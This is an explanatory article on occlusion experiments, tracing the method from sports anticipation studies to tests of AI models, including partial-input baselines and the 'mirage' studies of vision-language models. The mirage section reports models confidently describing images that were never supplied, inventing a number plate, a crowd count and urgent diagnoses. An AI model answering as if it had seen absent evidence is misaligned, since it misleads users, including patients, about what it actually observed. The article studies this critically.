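# Occlusion experiments: finding which cues a model relies on, and when

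## What an occlusion experiment is and where the method comes from

An occlusion experiment removes chosen information from an input and measures how the prediction changes. The aim is to find out which cues a predictor relies on, and when. A cue is a piece of the input that carries information about the answer, such as the angle of a player's hip or one word in a question. Sports scientists developed the method on people. In one of the earliest cases, tennis players had to predict where a serve would go before the opponent struck the ball. Researchers now run such experiments on AI models by cutting a video short, covering part of an image, deleting words from a question or stopping a language model partway through its written reasoning.

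According to *The kinematics of the return of serve in tennis*, an elite player returning a fast serve has as little as 400 milliseconds to respond after the racquet meets the ball. Müller, Morris-Binelli and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Visual Anticipation in Sport Through Temporal Occlusion Training*, point out that choosing a response and carrying it out takes longer than the ball takes to arrive. So the returner has to predict, basing part of the decision on the server's movements before contact or on what they know of the server's habits.

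An eye tracker can easily record where a returner looks, but not which movements the returner uses to anticipate the shot. *Expertise-driven temporal gaze dynamics during anticipation in volleyball* (Kanatschnig, Korda and colleagues, 2025) used eye tracking to compare how often, and for how long, the eyes of professionals, amateurs and novices came to rest. But a player can look straight at the racquet while picking up the turn of the shoulders in peripheral vision, or stare at the hips and get nothing from them.

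Another way to find out which cues people use is to ask them, but people can be very good at predicting and still be wrong about how they do it. The professionals interviewed for *Returning Serve in Tennis* named the ball toss as the main thing they watch in the service action, and they may well be right. But when Bruce Abernethy and David Russell studied expert badminton players in the 1980s, the players said they used the moment when racquet meets shuttle, while occlusion tests showed that they were relying on the arm that held the racquet, as Müller, Dekker and colleagues (2022) recount in *Attributes of Expert Anticipation Should Inform the Design of Virtual Reality Simulators*.

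### Stopping the film

Temporal occlusion, or truncation, means removing everything after a chosen point in a sequence. Most later authors trace it to a study by Jones and Miles (1978), who showed tennis players film of serves from the receiver's point of view and had them mark on a scale drawing of the court where the ball would land. According to Smeeton, Hüttermann and Williams, in *Postural cues, biological motion perception, and anticipation in sport*, the film stopped 42 milliseconds before the racquet struck the ball, at contact, or 335 milliseconds after contact. The experts were much more accurate than the less expert players, and they beat chance even when the film stopped before contact. Since those clips showed no ball flight, the experts must have relied on the server's movements up to that point.

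*Directional Control in Tennis Serves Performed by Elite Players* (Chow, Carlton and colleagues, 2005) gives the average accuracy of Jones and Miles's experts as only 40% when the options were left, right and straight at the receiver. Guessing among three equally likely options would give 33%. Chow and colleagues do not say which stopping point the 40% figure belongs to.

Abernethy and Zawi, in *Pickup of Essential Kinematics Underpins Expert Perception of Movement Patterns*, cite a temporal occlusion study by Enberg from 1968, which predates Jones and Miles's work. After 1978, the method spread to squash, cricket, volleyball, field hockey and soccer. It is still in use. In *Effects of progressive temporal-occlusion training on early anticipation of forehand drop-shot direction*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested badminton players with clips that stopped as little as 40 milliseconds before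 contact.

A single stopping point shows only that something useful came before it, but using several narrows down when it appeared. In *Probing Expert Anticipation With the Temporal Occlusion Paradigm*, Farrow, Abernethy and Jackson (2005) had 11 skilled and 16 novice tennis players predict whether filmed serves would go left or right. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The accuracies below are averaged over both groups and the experiment's two display formats.

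| Where the view of the serve ended | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 600 ms before contact | 58% |
| 300 ms before contact | 57% |
| At contact | 74% |
| 300 ms after contact | 98% |

Subtracting accuracy at one cut from accuracy at the next shows how much viewers gained from the added footage. Accuracy rose by 17 points between the second cut and the third, so viewers used information about direction from the last 300 milliseconds before contact, unless they improved merely because they watched for longer, a possibility this experiment was designed to test. The further rise after contact comes mostly from seeing the ball's flight, which reveals its direction.

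These particular viewers got no better during the flat stretch between 600 and 300 milliseconds, but something informative may still happen there.

### Hiding part of the picture

Stopping the film cannot isolate a cue, because several cues change at the same time. In the last 300 milliseconds of a serve, the ball drops, the trunk turns, the arm comes through and the racquet head accelerates, so any of these could explain an improvement in viewers' predictions over that interval. Spatial occlusion, or masking, removes one part of the input and leaves the rest. In sports films, the experimenter covers the hips or the racquet with a black box, or edits the body part out so that the background shows through, usually for the whole clip. The clip normally also stops at contact, since otherwise viewers could see the ball's direction.

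Jackson and Mogan (2007) did this with tennis serves. Jalali, Martin and colleagues (2018) report in *Classification Videos Reveal the Visual Information Driving Complex Real-World Speeded Decisions* that the experts still predicted serve direction better than chance when they could not see the server's lower body, but not when the mask covered the ball toss. Masking the arm and racquet also reduced their accuracy, though less.

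If accuracy falls under a mask, it is fairly safe to conclude that the viewers were using something in the hidden region. But the hidden cue may work only in combination with others, and testing whether it is enough by itself requires masking everything else. Jackson, Abernethy and Wernhart, in *Sensitivity to fine-grained and coarse visual information*, describe such a condition from the same 2007 study: skilled players could predict direction when only the toss and the server's head were visible. They suspect that the players relied on the position of the ball relative to the head, which neither the toss nor the head would supply alone.

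Occlusion experiments are useful because measurements of the server cannot settle which cues the receiver uses. Jackson and Mogan's experts needed to see the toss, although earlier measurements suggested it would be of little use. Chow and colleagues filmed professionals at the 1996 Olympics and compared serves to the centre line with serves to the side line. The sideways position of the ball at impact differed by about ten centimetres, which they thought was probably too small to mean much to a receiver. Both findings may be correct, since the two studies used different servers.

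### Why researchers compare experts with novices

Most of these studies test players at two or more skill levels. If only novices were tested and they did no better at a later stopping point than at an earlier one, this could mean either that the film between those points contains nothing useful or that novices fail to pick it up. If experts watching the same film do improve over that interval, it must contain useful information.

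Abernethy and Russell (1987) found this pattern. They stopped films of badminton strokes at 167 and 83 milliseconds before contact, at contact and at two later points, and asked experts and novices to predict where the shuttle would land. The experts' predictions improved between the first and second stopping points, while the novices' began to improve only in the final 83 milliseconds before contact. Masking the racquet made both groups' predictions worse, and masking the arm as well made only the experts' worse still, which suggests that the novices were not using information from the arm. Masking the head or the lower body harmed neither group. Abernethy and Zawi note that those regions may carry no information, or may carry only information that the racquet also provides.

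The difference between experts and novices varies across studies. When Abernethy and Zawi showed the same film to 12 experts from the Malaysian national squad and 12 recreational players, and asked only for the direction of the stroke, the experts' early gain did not reappear. But the experts were already above chance at the earliest cut, so they must have picked up some information before it. In the laboratory experiment by Farrow and colleagues, skilled players averaged 74% and novices 70%, a difference that just missed statistical significance. *Badminton expertise shapes cue extraction and evidence accumulation during perceptual prediction* cites recent reviews and meta-analyses that find a moderate to large expert advantage across the literature.

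### From a player to a trained model

The same logic applies almost unchanged when a trained model takes the player's place. The input may be video frames, a photograph or a passage of text, and the prediction is the model's answer. Many models also compute a confidence for each possible answer, a number between 0 and 1. If accuracy rises when the input runs a little longer, the model used information in the added part. If accuracy falls when part of the input is masked, the model was using something in that part (with a reservation about the mask itself, discussed below). Researchers can also compare two models on the same truncated clips, as they compare experts with novices. If only one model improves when the clips are extended through an interval, the other is missing information that was there.

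Results are hard to interpret without the chance level, which is the accuracy of guessing without any relevant information. With two equally common outcomes, it is 50%. If the correct answer were "right" for 60% of a test set, a model that always answered "right" would score 60% without using the input, so other scores should be compared with 60%.

Attribution methods are another way to study what a model relies on. They give each part of an input a score for its contribution to one prediction. Some calculate how much the output would shift if a pixel changed very slightly, and others hide parts of the input in many combinations and divide the effect among the parts. An occlusion experiment measures only how much the prediction changes when particular information is removed.

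Occlusion experiments on models avoid several problems that sports scientists face with human participants. Human trials are scarce. Jalali and colleagues needed sessions of about two hours to collect 384 masked trials for each of two types of stroke. In their second experiment, Farrow and colleagues tested 29 players on a real court, using goggles that turned opaque at a chosen moment. Each player faced at least 156 serves, but only 16 players had enough usable trials for the main analysis. People also get tired and remember what they have seen. Jalali and colleagues showed each of 24 clips 16 times per block, and had to exclude beforehand any clip with an oddity that viewers might learn to recognise. A model can process one clip under thousands of different masks. As long as its weights (the numbers set by training) stay fixed and it processes each clip separately, earlier clips don't affect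 later results.

Confidence is also easier to measure in a model than in a person. Jackson, Abernethy and Wernhart had players rate theirs from 1 to 5 while watching blurred film, and found that going from moderate to heavy blur made predictions before contact more accurate but left the players less sure of them. A model's confidence is an exact number, available on every trial, and it can show an effect even when the answer stays the same. If masking the hips lowers the confidence in "left" from 0.9 to 0.6, the answer is still "left", but the mask has clearly removed or disturbed something. A model may give 0.9 confidence to answers that are correct only 70% of the time, but the change in confidence is still informative as long as one doesn't read the number as the probability of being right.

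Occlusion results are harder to interpret for a model than for a person, and this causes a good deal of trouble in practice. A goalkeeper who sees a black box over a striker's hips understands that something is blocking the view and relies on what is still visible. A model trained only on unoccluded clips may never have processed a black box in that position. Its prediction may change because the hips are hidden, or because the box is an unfamiliar pattern that happens to push the output one way. The drop in accuracy looks the same in both cases. Researchers call the second effect missingness bias.

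### The penalty classifier

Sports scientists have long used penalty kicks in occlusion experiments, and the kicks suit the method well. *Information Accrual From the Period Preceding Racket-Ball Contact for Tennis Ground Strokes* (2019) describes a typical experiment in which a goalkeeper watches films of penalties and predicts left or right. The film stops at or before contact, and the striker's hips may be removed from the image. Models have also been trained to predict a kick's direction. In *Predicting Penalty Kick Direction Using Multi-Modal Deep Learning with Pose-Guided Attention*, Ranasinghe and Ranasinghe (2025) trained one on 755 kicks from match footage to predict left, middle or right before the foot meets the ball. It combines the video frames with the positions of the kicker's joints. *Predicting Soccer Penalty Kick Direction Using Human Action Recognition* (2025) presents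 a dataset of 1,010 clips and a model that uses the kicker's actions and some background data about the kick, but not the path of the ball.

From here on, the example is an imaginary classifier with invented numbers. It takes video of a penalty taker, from the start of the run-up to the moment the foot touches the ball, and predicts whether the kick will go left or right, with a confidence for each. Its test set contains 500 clips not used in training, half of them kicks to the left and half to the right. It gets 400 of them right, or 80%. Tossing a coin would get about 250 right, which is the chance level of 50%, and seldom more than 275.

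Every clip ends at contact, so the classifier must be predicting the direction from something other than the ball's flight. It may be using cues a coach would suspect, such as the hips, the standing foot or the angle of the run-up. But training doesn't limit it to those cues, and its 80% accuracy could equally be due in part to the goalkeeper's early lean at the edge of the frame, or to a quirk in how someone trimmed the clips.

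## Deciding whether to test what the input contains or what the model uses

Suppose a coach wants to know whether a kicker's hips reveal the direction of a penalty, and an engineer wants to know whether the imaginary penalty classifier uses the hips. Both could start by covering everything in the clips except the hips. The coach should then train a new classifier on the covered clips, to test whether any predictor could find the direction from the hips. The engineer should instead run the existing classifier on the covered clips without training it further.

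The coach is asking about availability, which means whether the remaining input contains enough information for some predictor to find the answer. The engineer wants to know about reliance, or whether this particular trained model uses a given cue. Suppose the new classifier gets 70% right from the hips alone and the original, frozen one gets 52%, where chance is 50%. The hips then contain a good deal of information about direction, but the original classifier can't predict direction from them alone. If the coach had run only the frozen classifier, he would have wrongly given up on the hips. The engineer might have concluded that the original could predict from the hips alone if she had only trained a new classifier.

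If a frozen model beats chance on the covered clips, the clips must contain some information about direction, even if it comes from the shape of the cover. The clips can also contain that information when the frozen model doesn't beat chance, as in the 70% and 52% results. A new predictor that does badly is weaker evidence than one that does well, because it may have had too few examples or been the wrong kind of model. Sports scientists have the same problem with novices, who can miss a cue that is clearly present.

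Some researchers also retrain the model on inputs masked with black boxes, so that the masks are no longer unfamiliar. But the results then describe the retrained model, not the original.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A cue is necessary if removing it changes the prediction, and sufficient if showing it alone preserves the prediction. So far the engineer has tested only whether the hips are sufficient. Testing both gives four possible outcomes.

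| | Showing the cue alone preserves the prediction | Showing the cue alone does not preserve it |
|---|---|---|
| **Removing the cue changes the prediction** | The model relies on the cue, and nothing else in the input makes up for its loss | The model relies on the cue, but only together with something else |
| **Removing the cue does not change the prediction** | The model can use the cue, but the rest of the input leads to the same answer | No evidence that the model uses the cue, though it may use it in combination with others and have a substitute |

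People most often make mistakes in the bottom row. The classifier may use both the hips and the standing foot but need only one of them, so if hiding the hips changes nothing, that doesn't show that the classifier ignores them.

Sufficiency tests can also mislead, because the classifier must answer left or right even when the whole frame is black. If it answers "left" to a black frame, every cue will look sufficient for every "left" prediction. It helps to record that default answer first, and to count a cue as sufficient only if it does better than the black frame.

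Both definitions concern the model's prediction, whether or not it is correct. Many studies instead report accuracy, which can stay the same even when predictions change. For example, if a mask changes the predictions for 40 of the 500 clips from right to wrong and for another 40 from wrong to right, accuracy stays at 80%.

### Classifiers trained on part of the input

The best-known availability experiments concern natural language inference. In this task, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether, given the premise, the hypothesis is definitely true (entailment), definitely not true (contradiction) or possibly true (neutral). Since the label describes how the two sentences relate, the hypothesis alone should be little help in predicting it.

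The hypothesis alone often helps a classifier predict the label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on only the hypotheses. On SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs, it labelled 67.0% of the test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, which covers more kinds of writing, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested a hypothesis-only neural network on ten datasets. It scored 69.0% on SNLI and beat the most common label on six of the ten datasets, but did no better than that label on the other four.

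The cause was how crowd workers had written the hypotheses. They were given a caption as the premise and had to quickly invent one hypothesis for each label. To contradict the caption, many wrote "nobody" or "no", or described someone sleeping. To write a neutral hypothesis, they often added a purpose or a cause, which made the sentence longer. No single example looks suspicious, but a classifier trained on hundreds of thousands of them can learn these patterns.

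Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, most papers on detecting the disease from chest X-rays took all their COVID images from one collection and the other images from elsewhere. Maguolo and Nanni (2020) ran the same kind of experiment on chest X-rays in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*. They blacked out the centre of each image, hiding most of the lungs, which a doctor would examine, and trained a network to tell which of four collections the image came from. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random image from one class above a random image from the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the largest mask, the AUC for each pair of collections was between 0.928 and 0.999. A classifier in those early papers could therefore have separated COVID images from the others by recognising the collection.

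They then trained networks to separate COVID images from the rest, with the lungs still covered, and tested them with non-COVID images from a collection left out of training. The AUC fell to between 0.36 and 0.68. The borders of the images had mostly contained information about where the images came from. A later review, *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020), examined 61 studies of COVID imaging models and found that none of the models was of potential clinical use, because of flawed methods, underlying biases or both.

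Covering a skin lesion is harder, because the cover itself can be informative. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) trained networks to recognise melanoma from images with progressively more removed. First they blacked out the lesion, which left its outline. Then they used a rectangle, which hid the outline but still showed the lesion's rough size, a useful cue because melanomas tend to be big. Finally they made every rectangle at least 250 by 250 pixels, about 70% of the 299-by-299 picture. Even the network trained on these last images beat the AUC of 0.67 that 157 German dermatologists had achieved on a benchmark of uncovered images. The comparison is loose, since the dermatologists judged a different set of 100 images. Some size information also remained, because lesions too big for the standard square got a larger one. But the network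 was plainly getting useful information from healthy skin, ruler marks or other traces of how someone took the photograph. In *Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset*, Trivedi, Muppalla and colleagues (2020) used masks that kept the lesion's shape, and their model did no better than models trained without any clinically meaningful information.

### Why a failed partial input proves little

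*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) showed why a model trained on only part of the input can do badly even when the dataset contains shortcuts. By 2018, some researchers were already taking a dataset to be free of shortcuts if a model trained on half the input did badly. The paper describes a partial-input baseline as a four-step procedure: choose a part of the input, cut every training and test example down to it, train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set, and test it on the reduced test set. A low score means only that this model found no pattern in this part.

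To illustrate the point, they built a dataset that gave each premise one code word and each hypothesis another. Premise word A with hypothesis word B meant entailment, A with F meant contradiction and A with D meant neutral. The other premise words worked the same way, with the pairings shuffled. Each code word occurs equally often with all three labels, so one code word alone gives no information about the label. A model given both halves of the input can determine the label from the two code words without using any of the English text.

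Penalties are a more natural case. When kickers open their hips, right-footed ones tend to send the ball to the right and left-footed ones to the left. In a test set with equal numbers of right- and left-footed kickers, and equal numbers of open and closed hips, neither the kicking foot nor the hips would predict direction alone, but together they would predict it well.

Real data contain such combinations too. Feng and colleagues trained a language model on SNLI hypotheses alone, and it scored 70.1%. Adding only the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%, which cut the errors by about 15% (4.5 of 29.9 points). For example, the model learned to predict contradiction when the premise's last noun is "camera" and the hypothesis has a boy crying, presumably because people in photographs smile at cameras.

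### From what a model could ignore to what it does ignore

A shortcut in the data is a reason to suspect that a model trained on that data uses the shortcut, but it isn't proof. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got right and examples that it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second, and the researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts in the hypothesis. The gap suggests this but doesn't prove it, because the first group may also be easier for reasons unrelated to artifacts. The 72.7% score on the second group also means that the full model relied substantially on information the simple classifier didn't use.

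A better test keeps the shortcut in place and changes the right answer. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, trained one model on hypotheses alone, which scored 70% on SNLI, and another on full premise-hypothesis pairs, which scored 91%. They picked examples that a simple model had labelled correctly, most of which probably contained a shortcut, and rewrote the premises by hand so that the labels changed. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise set in a green field, but becomes true when the premise is rewritten to put the girl and the ox in the Sahara. A model that used only the hypothesis would give the same answer both times.

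The full model mostly followed the new premise. Accuracy on the edited SNLI examples was between 76% and 90% for five of the six kinds of label change, but only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment. These figures are rough because there were 50 examples of each kind. Still, "they don't" in the title is a little too strong even for this model. A wider study, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that models trained on full inputs may still rely on the half-input shortcut, depending on the task and the data.

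*Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports that three language models trained on full MultiNLI pairs did no better than always choosing the most common label when the premise was deleted. They scored 35.2% to 35.5% on the first of MultiNLI's two development sets, which hold examples kept out of training. Gururangan and colleagues' classifier had scored 53.9% on the corresponding test set from hypotheses alone, so the hypotheses contained information that the frozen models failed to extract. *Stress Test Evaluation* goes too far in taking this as a sign that the models don't exploit the shortcut, because they had never seen a missing premise in training, and an unfamiliar input can push every answer towards one label. The same objection applies to *Statistically Profiling Biases in Natural Language Reasoning Datasets and Models*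 (2021), which ran such deletions on four models and ten datasets and judged the two models that did worse on hypotheses alone to be the more robust.

A model sometimes ignores the better cue. In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained a network on pictures where both the number of crosses and the position of a planted box gave the class. When they reversed the box's position, the AUC dropped to 0, so the network had relied entirely on the box's position.

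Another way to test what a model uses is to edit one cue without changing the right answer. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies this to AI judges that look for the error in a record of another system's steps. The test moves one cue within the record and leaves the error where it is. If the judge's answer changes, moving the cue must be the only cause.

### Answering questions about missing images

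People also confuse availability with reliance when they discuss a well-known result about models that take both images and text. In *Mirage* (March 2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues first asked such models 200 questions about images without attaching any, for example what fracture an X-ray showed. On average, the models described the missing image without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro reported the number plate "BYR 3342" on a nonexistent car and counted exactly 98 people in a nonexistent crowd. Asadi and colleagues called this the mirage effect. They also asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, again without attaching any. It named diseases far more often than it called the image normal, and some of those diseases need urgent treatment.

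How often models answer as if they had seen a missing image depends on the prompt's wording. Adding an instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. Carnegie Mellon University reports a lower rate in *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data*. In about 11,700 replies to medical questions, Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini declined 82% of the time because there was no image and invented a diagnosis 18% of the time.

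In the next experiment, Asadi and colleagues used occlusion on frozen models. They ran GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six benchmarks, three medical and three general, once with the images or video frames and once without. The prompts were identical, so they did not indicate that anything was missing. Their "mirage score" is the accuracy without images divided by the accuracy with them. Averaged over the benchmarks, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. Scores on individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

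The prompts also named the benchmark, and in a separate test, naming it raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images. Some of the retained accuracy may therefore come from knowledge of that benchmark, including questions that appeared in the model's training data.

Asadi and colleagues then ran an availability experiment. They took a small text-only language model, with 3 billion parameters, and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. The model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so its earlier training was unlikely to have included the questions. On held-out questions it beat all the frontier models tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had no X-rays to read, but it had learned how the benchmark's questions and answer options go together, and the radiologists presumably hadn't studied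 100,000 examples of those. So the wording of the questions gives away many of the answers. The experiment doesn't show whether GPT-5.1 or Gemini uses the same giveaways.

The result of removing an image can depend on whether the prompt mentions that it is missing. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks tried when the prompt said the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when the prompt didn't mention it. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it scored higher without the mention in 23 subjects, lower in 5 and the same in 2. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model told to guess becomes more conservative, while one that answers as if it had the image also uses hidden patterns in the benchmark, but they did not look inside the models to check. Benchmark designers who filter out questions by asking a model to guess will probably leave in some that it could have answered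 without the image.

### Correcting for chance

The mirage score has a simpler problem. Imagine a set of yes-no questions on which a model scores 60% without the image and 80% with it. The ratio is 75%, which sounds as if the image hardly matters. But a coin would score 50%. The model is 10 points above chance without the image and 30 points above with it, so it has kept a third of what it could do:

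(60 − 50) / (80 − 50) = 33%

If *c* is the chance level, the share of above-chance accuracy that survives without images is (accuracy without images − *c*) / (accuracy with images − *c*). On a yes-no benchmark, a model that scores 80% with images but learns nothing from the questions would still score 50% without images, giving an uncorrected ratio of 62.5%. Yes-no benchmarks are the most affected. One of the three medical benchmarks in *Mirage* consists of yes-no questions, which may partly explain why the medical scores look so high.

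Asadi and colleagues give enough counts to make the correction for GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks, two with five answer options and one with four.

| Benchmark | Without images | With images | Chance | Uncorrected ratio | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 43.8% | 61.5% | 20% | 71% | 57% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 43.9% | 65.5% | 20% | 67% | 52% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 47.9% | 76.0% | 25% | 63% | 45% |

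About half of the above-chance accuracy remains, which is still a lot for benchmarks meant to test vision. By the paper's counts, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images and 68.8% with them, so the images added 36.7 points, more than the model scored without them. Yet Asadi and colleagues state that the accuracy without images was larger than the gain from images in every case they tested. Perhaps the counts come from a separate run.

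Chance also affects B-Clean, a proposed remedy that deletes every question that at least one of the compared models answers correctly without the image. B-Clean left 240 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions. But if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of questions, so luck could account for a large part of the deletions. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) applied the same rule to five models, including the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It flagged 61% of the multiple-choice questions, while pure guessing would have flagged 70%. It also flagged 17.5% of the open-ended questions other than yes-no ones, which is more informative because models have almost no chance of guessing those correctly.

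How much images help depends heavily on the benchmark. They raised the five models' average accuracy from 12% to 89% on questions about scanned documents, but only from 41% to 43% on MedXpertQA-MM. In Asadi and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1 gained over 21 points from images on MedXpertQA-MM, but those tests let models reason at length. Ahmed and colleagues cut most replies off at 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and used a sample of 500 questions, so the smaller gain doesn't necessarily mean the five models are worse at using images. GPT-5.5's own figures are of little use here because 79% of its replies without images were empty, and an empty reply is not a refusal to answer.

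### Whether the model uses an image it does have

A model that can answer a question without the image may still use the image when it is there, and deleting the image cannot rule that out. Asadi and colleagues agree: "We do not claim that models never use images". Their counts show that GPT-5.1 does use them. It answered 456 MicroVQA questions correctly without images and about 641 with them, so the images helped with at least 185, leaving aside random variation between runs. It is unknown whether the model also used the images, when it had them, on the 456 questions it could answer without them.

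In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tried to find out by examining the internal activations of open-source models. They labelled a reply mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image, and not mirage-like if the model said it needed the image when none was provided. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read these activations, to tell the two kinds of reply apart while the image was present. On balanced pairs of replies to reworded versions of the same question, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, a simple probe of one kind of activation reached 72% for one model and 61% for another. Probes trained on the differences between paired replies reached 92% and 77%.

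They suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In the first, the model answers from habits of wording, and in the second, it builds something like a false image internally. Cleaning up the questions would help only with the first. But they leave the causal test of this idea to future work, and their label, which they call a behavioural proxy, cannot distinguish a model that ignores the image from one that uses it but would have given the same answer without it.

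Ahmed and colleagues put the distinction between the two questions into mathematics. Write Q for the question, V for the image and A for the correct answer. What the image adds is the conditional mutual information

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

where H measures the uncertainty that remains about the answer. This depends only on the data. Reliance depends on the model: they measure how far its answer probabilities shift, on average, when another image that could go with the same question replaces the original. If they never shift, the model ignores the image. They also prove that the best possible model that ignores images has a training loss only I(A; V | Q) higher than the best possible model that uses them. Where the questions nearly give the answers away, training hardly penalises a model for not looking.

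Swapping images is a more direct test of reliance than deleting them, provided the new image calls for a different answer. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) replaces the model's stored representation of one image with that of another partway through a reply. The swap made the model more likely to give the answer that fitted the new image, but only if it happened before the model had put the original image's content into words. Swapping in an unrelated image lowered accuracy by only about one point, so the disturbance alone can't easily explain the shift towards the new answer.

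## Cutting the input short to find when evidence arrives

A goalkeeper usually has to start diving before the ball moves, so it matters how early a kick's direction becomes predictable. To find out when the imaginary penalty classifier can first predict it, the engineer cuts every clip short at several points before contact and runs the frozen classifier on each shortened clip. She then plots accuracy against the cutoff point.

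Video researchers call this task early action prediction. *About Time*, a survey of the field by Stergiou and Poppe (2024), distinguishes it from recognition, in which the model sees the whole action, and from forecasting, in which it predicts an action that hasn't started.

### Running the experiment

The clips first need to be timed from a shared event. Run-ups differ in length, so two seconds into the clip one kicker may still be standing at the edge of the area while another is in mid-stride. Counting back from contact with the ball puts all the kickers at roughly the same stage of the movement. For hospital records, the shared event might be the onset of organ failure. For text, it makes sense to cut at the end of a clue or sentence, because a fixed word count would cut some clues off partway.

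Many studies of action recognition instead cut the input at a percentage of the action's length. This lets them pool actions of different lengths, but a system running live can't calculate the percentage until the action is over.

The cuts should be close together where the movement changes quickly, and at least one should come so early that the model ought to be guessing. If the model already beats chance at the earliest cut, as the Malaysian badminton experts did, the curve can't show when the evidence began. The engineer runs the same 500 clips at every cut, each as a separate input, and records the model's answer and confidence.

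| Clip ends | Correct out of 500 | Accuracy | Gain per 100 ms since the previous cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 ms before contact | 255 | 51% | – |
| 200 ms before contact | 300 | 60% | 4.5 points |
| 80 ms before contact | 370 | 74% | 11.7 points |
| At contact | 400 | 80% | 7.5 points |

### Reading the curve

People read three different things off such a curve and often mix them up. One is the earliest point where accuracy rises above chance. The standard error measures how far a score typically strays through luck. For guesses on 500 two-way clips, it is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or 2.2 percentage points. A score of 51% is less than half a standard error above chance, so it could easily be luck. A score of 60% is about 4.5 standard errors above chance, which guessing would almost never produce, so the classifier was using some evidence about direction by 200 milliseconds before contact.

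The model may have had a little evidence at 400 milliseconds too, since a true accuracy of 54% could easily produce a score of 51%. With 50,000 clips, even 51% would be clearly above chance. The first point above chance depends partly on the size of the test set, so a paper that reports it should also report the number of clips.

The interval of largest gain, here 200 to 80 milliseconds before contact, depends less on the number of clips. The gain per millisecond is also highest there, which is worth checking when the cuts are unevenly spaced. This interval is a good place to start for a coach deciding which part of the run-up to study.

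The point after which the prediction stays fixed has to come from individual clips. Accuracy rises by 30 clips between the last two cuts, but that could mean that 50 predictions changed from wrong to right and 20 from right to wrong. In that case 70 predictions were still open at 80 milliseconds, and the other 430 already matched the final answer. A fixed prediction need not rest on any evidence, either. If the classifier answers "left" to a black screen, it may answer "left" at every cut for some kicks without having picked up anything.

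The engineer should plot confidence as well, since it can start to rise before any answers change.

### More film also means more viewing time

A longer clip gives viewers more to see and also more time to take it in. Farrow and colleagues designed their tennis experiment to separate the two. They took eight serves from each of two servers, half to the left and half to the right. In the progressive version, each serve was shown from the beginning to each of five cuts, which made 80 clips. In the moving-window version, viewers saw the server get ready, then a blank, then 300 milliseconds of the serve. The window had four positions, each ending at the same moment as one of the progressive cuts, which made another 64 clips. All 27 players judged all 144 clips.

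Players still improved with the moving window, which suggests that they had not improved only because they watched for longer. They averaged 74.6% with the progressive clips and 69.5% with the windows, and the gap did not vary significantly from cut to cut. With both versions, players made big gains in the last 300 milliseconds before contact and in the 300 milliseconds after it. Farrow and colleagues attributed the lower scores with the window to the interrupted view.

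Their conclusion is solid for the final 300 milliseconds before contact but weaker for the earlier part of the serve. With progressive clips, accuracy rose from 52.6% at 900 milliseconds before contact to 63.3% at 600. The earliest window showed only the 300 milliseconds between those two cuts, and the published averages imply that players got only about 53% right from it. Perhaps that part of the serve helps only someone who has seen what led up to it, or one of the figures is due to chance. Each player saw only 16 clips per cut in each version, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between the two patterns.

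The on-court experiment repeated the comparison with players who tried to return real serves of 80 to 100 km/h. They wore earmuffs as well as the goggles, and the direction they moved counted as their prediction. An experimenter triggered the goggles by hand, which was imprecise, so the windows had to last 500 milliseconds and neighbouring windows could overlap. The main analysis covers nine skilled players and seven novices.

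| Latest point seen (approximate) | Progressive | Moving window |
|---|---|---|
| 600 ms before contact | 56.4% | 44.4% |
| 300 ms before contact | 44.6% | 51.5% |
| Contact | 59.0% | 57.6% |
| After contact | 86.9% | 93.5% |

The overall averages were almost identical, at 61.7% and 61.8%, but this time the pattern over time differed significantly. Between the first two cuts, accuracy fell with the progressive view and rose with the window. Farrow and colleagues suggest that something in the ball toss misleads players who have also seen the earlier movement, but sixteen players are too few to settle that. For the skilled players, the two designs again gave matching results for the last 300 milliseconds before contact.

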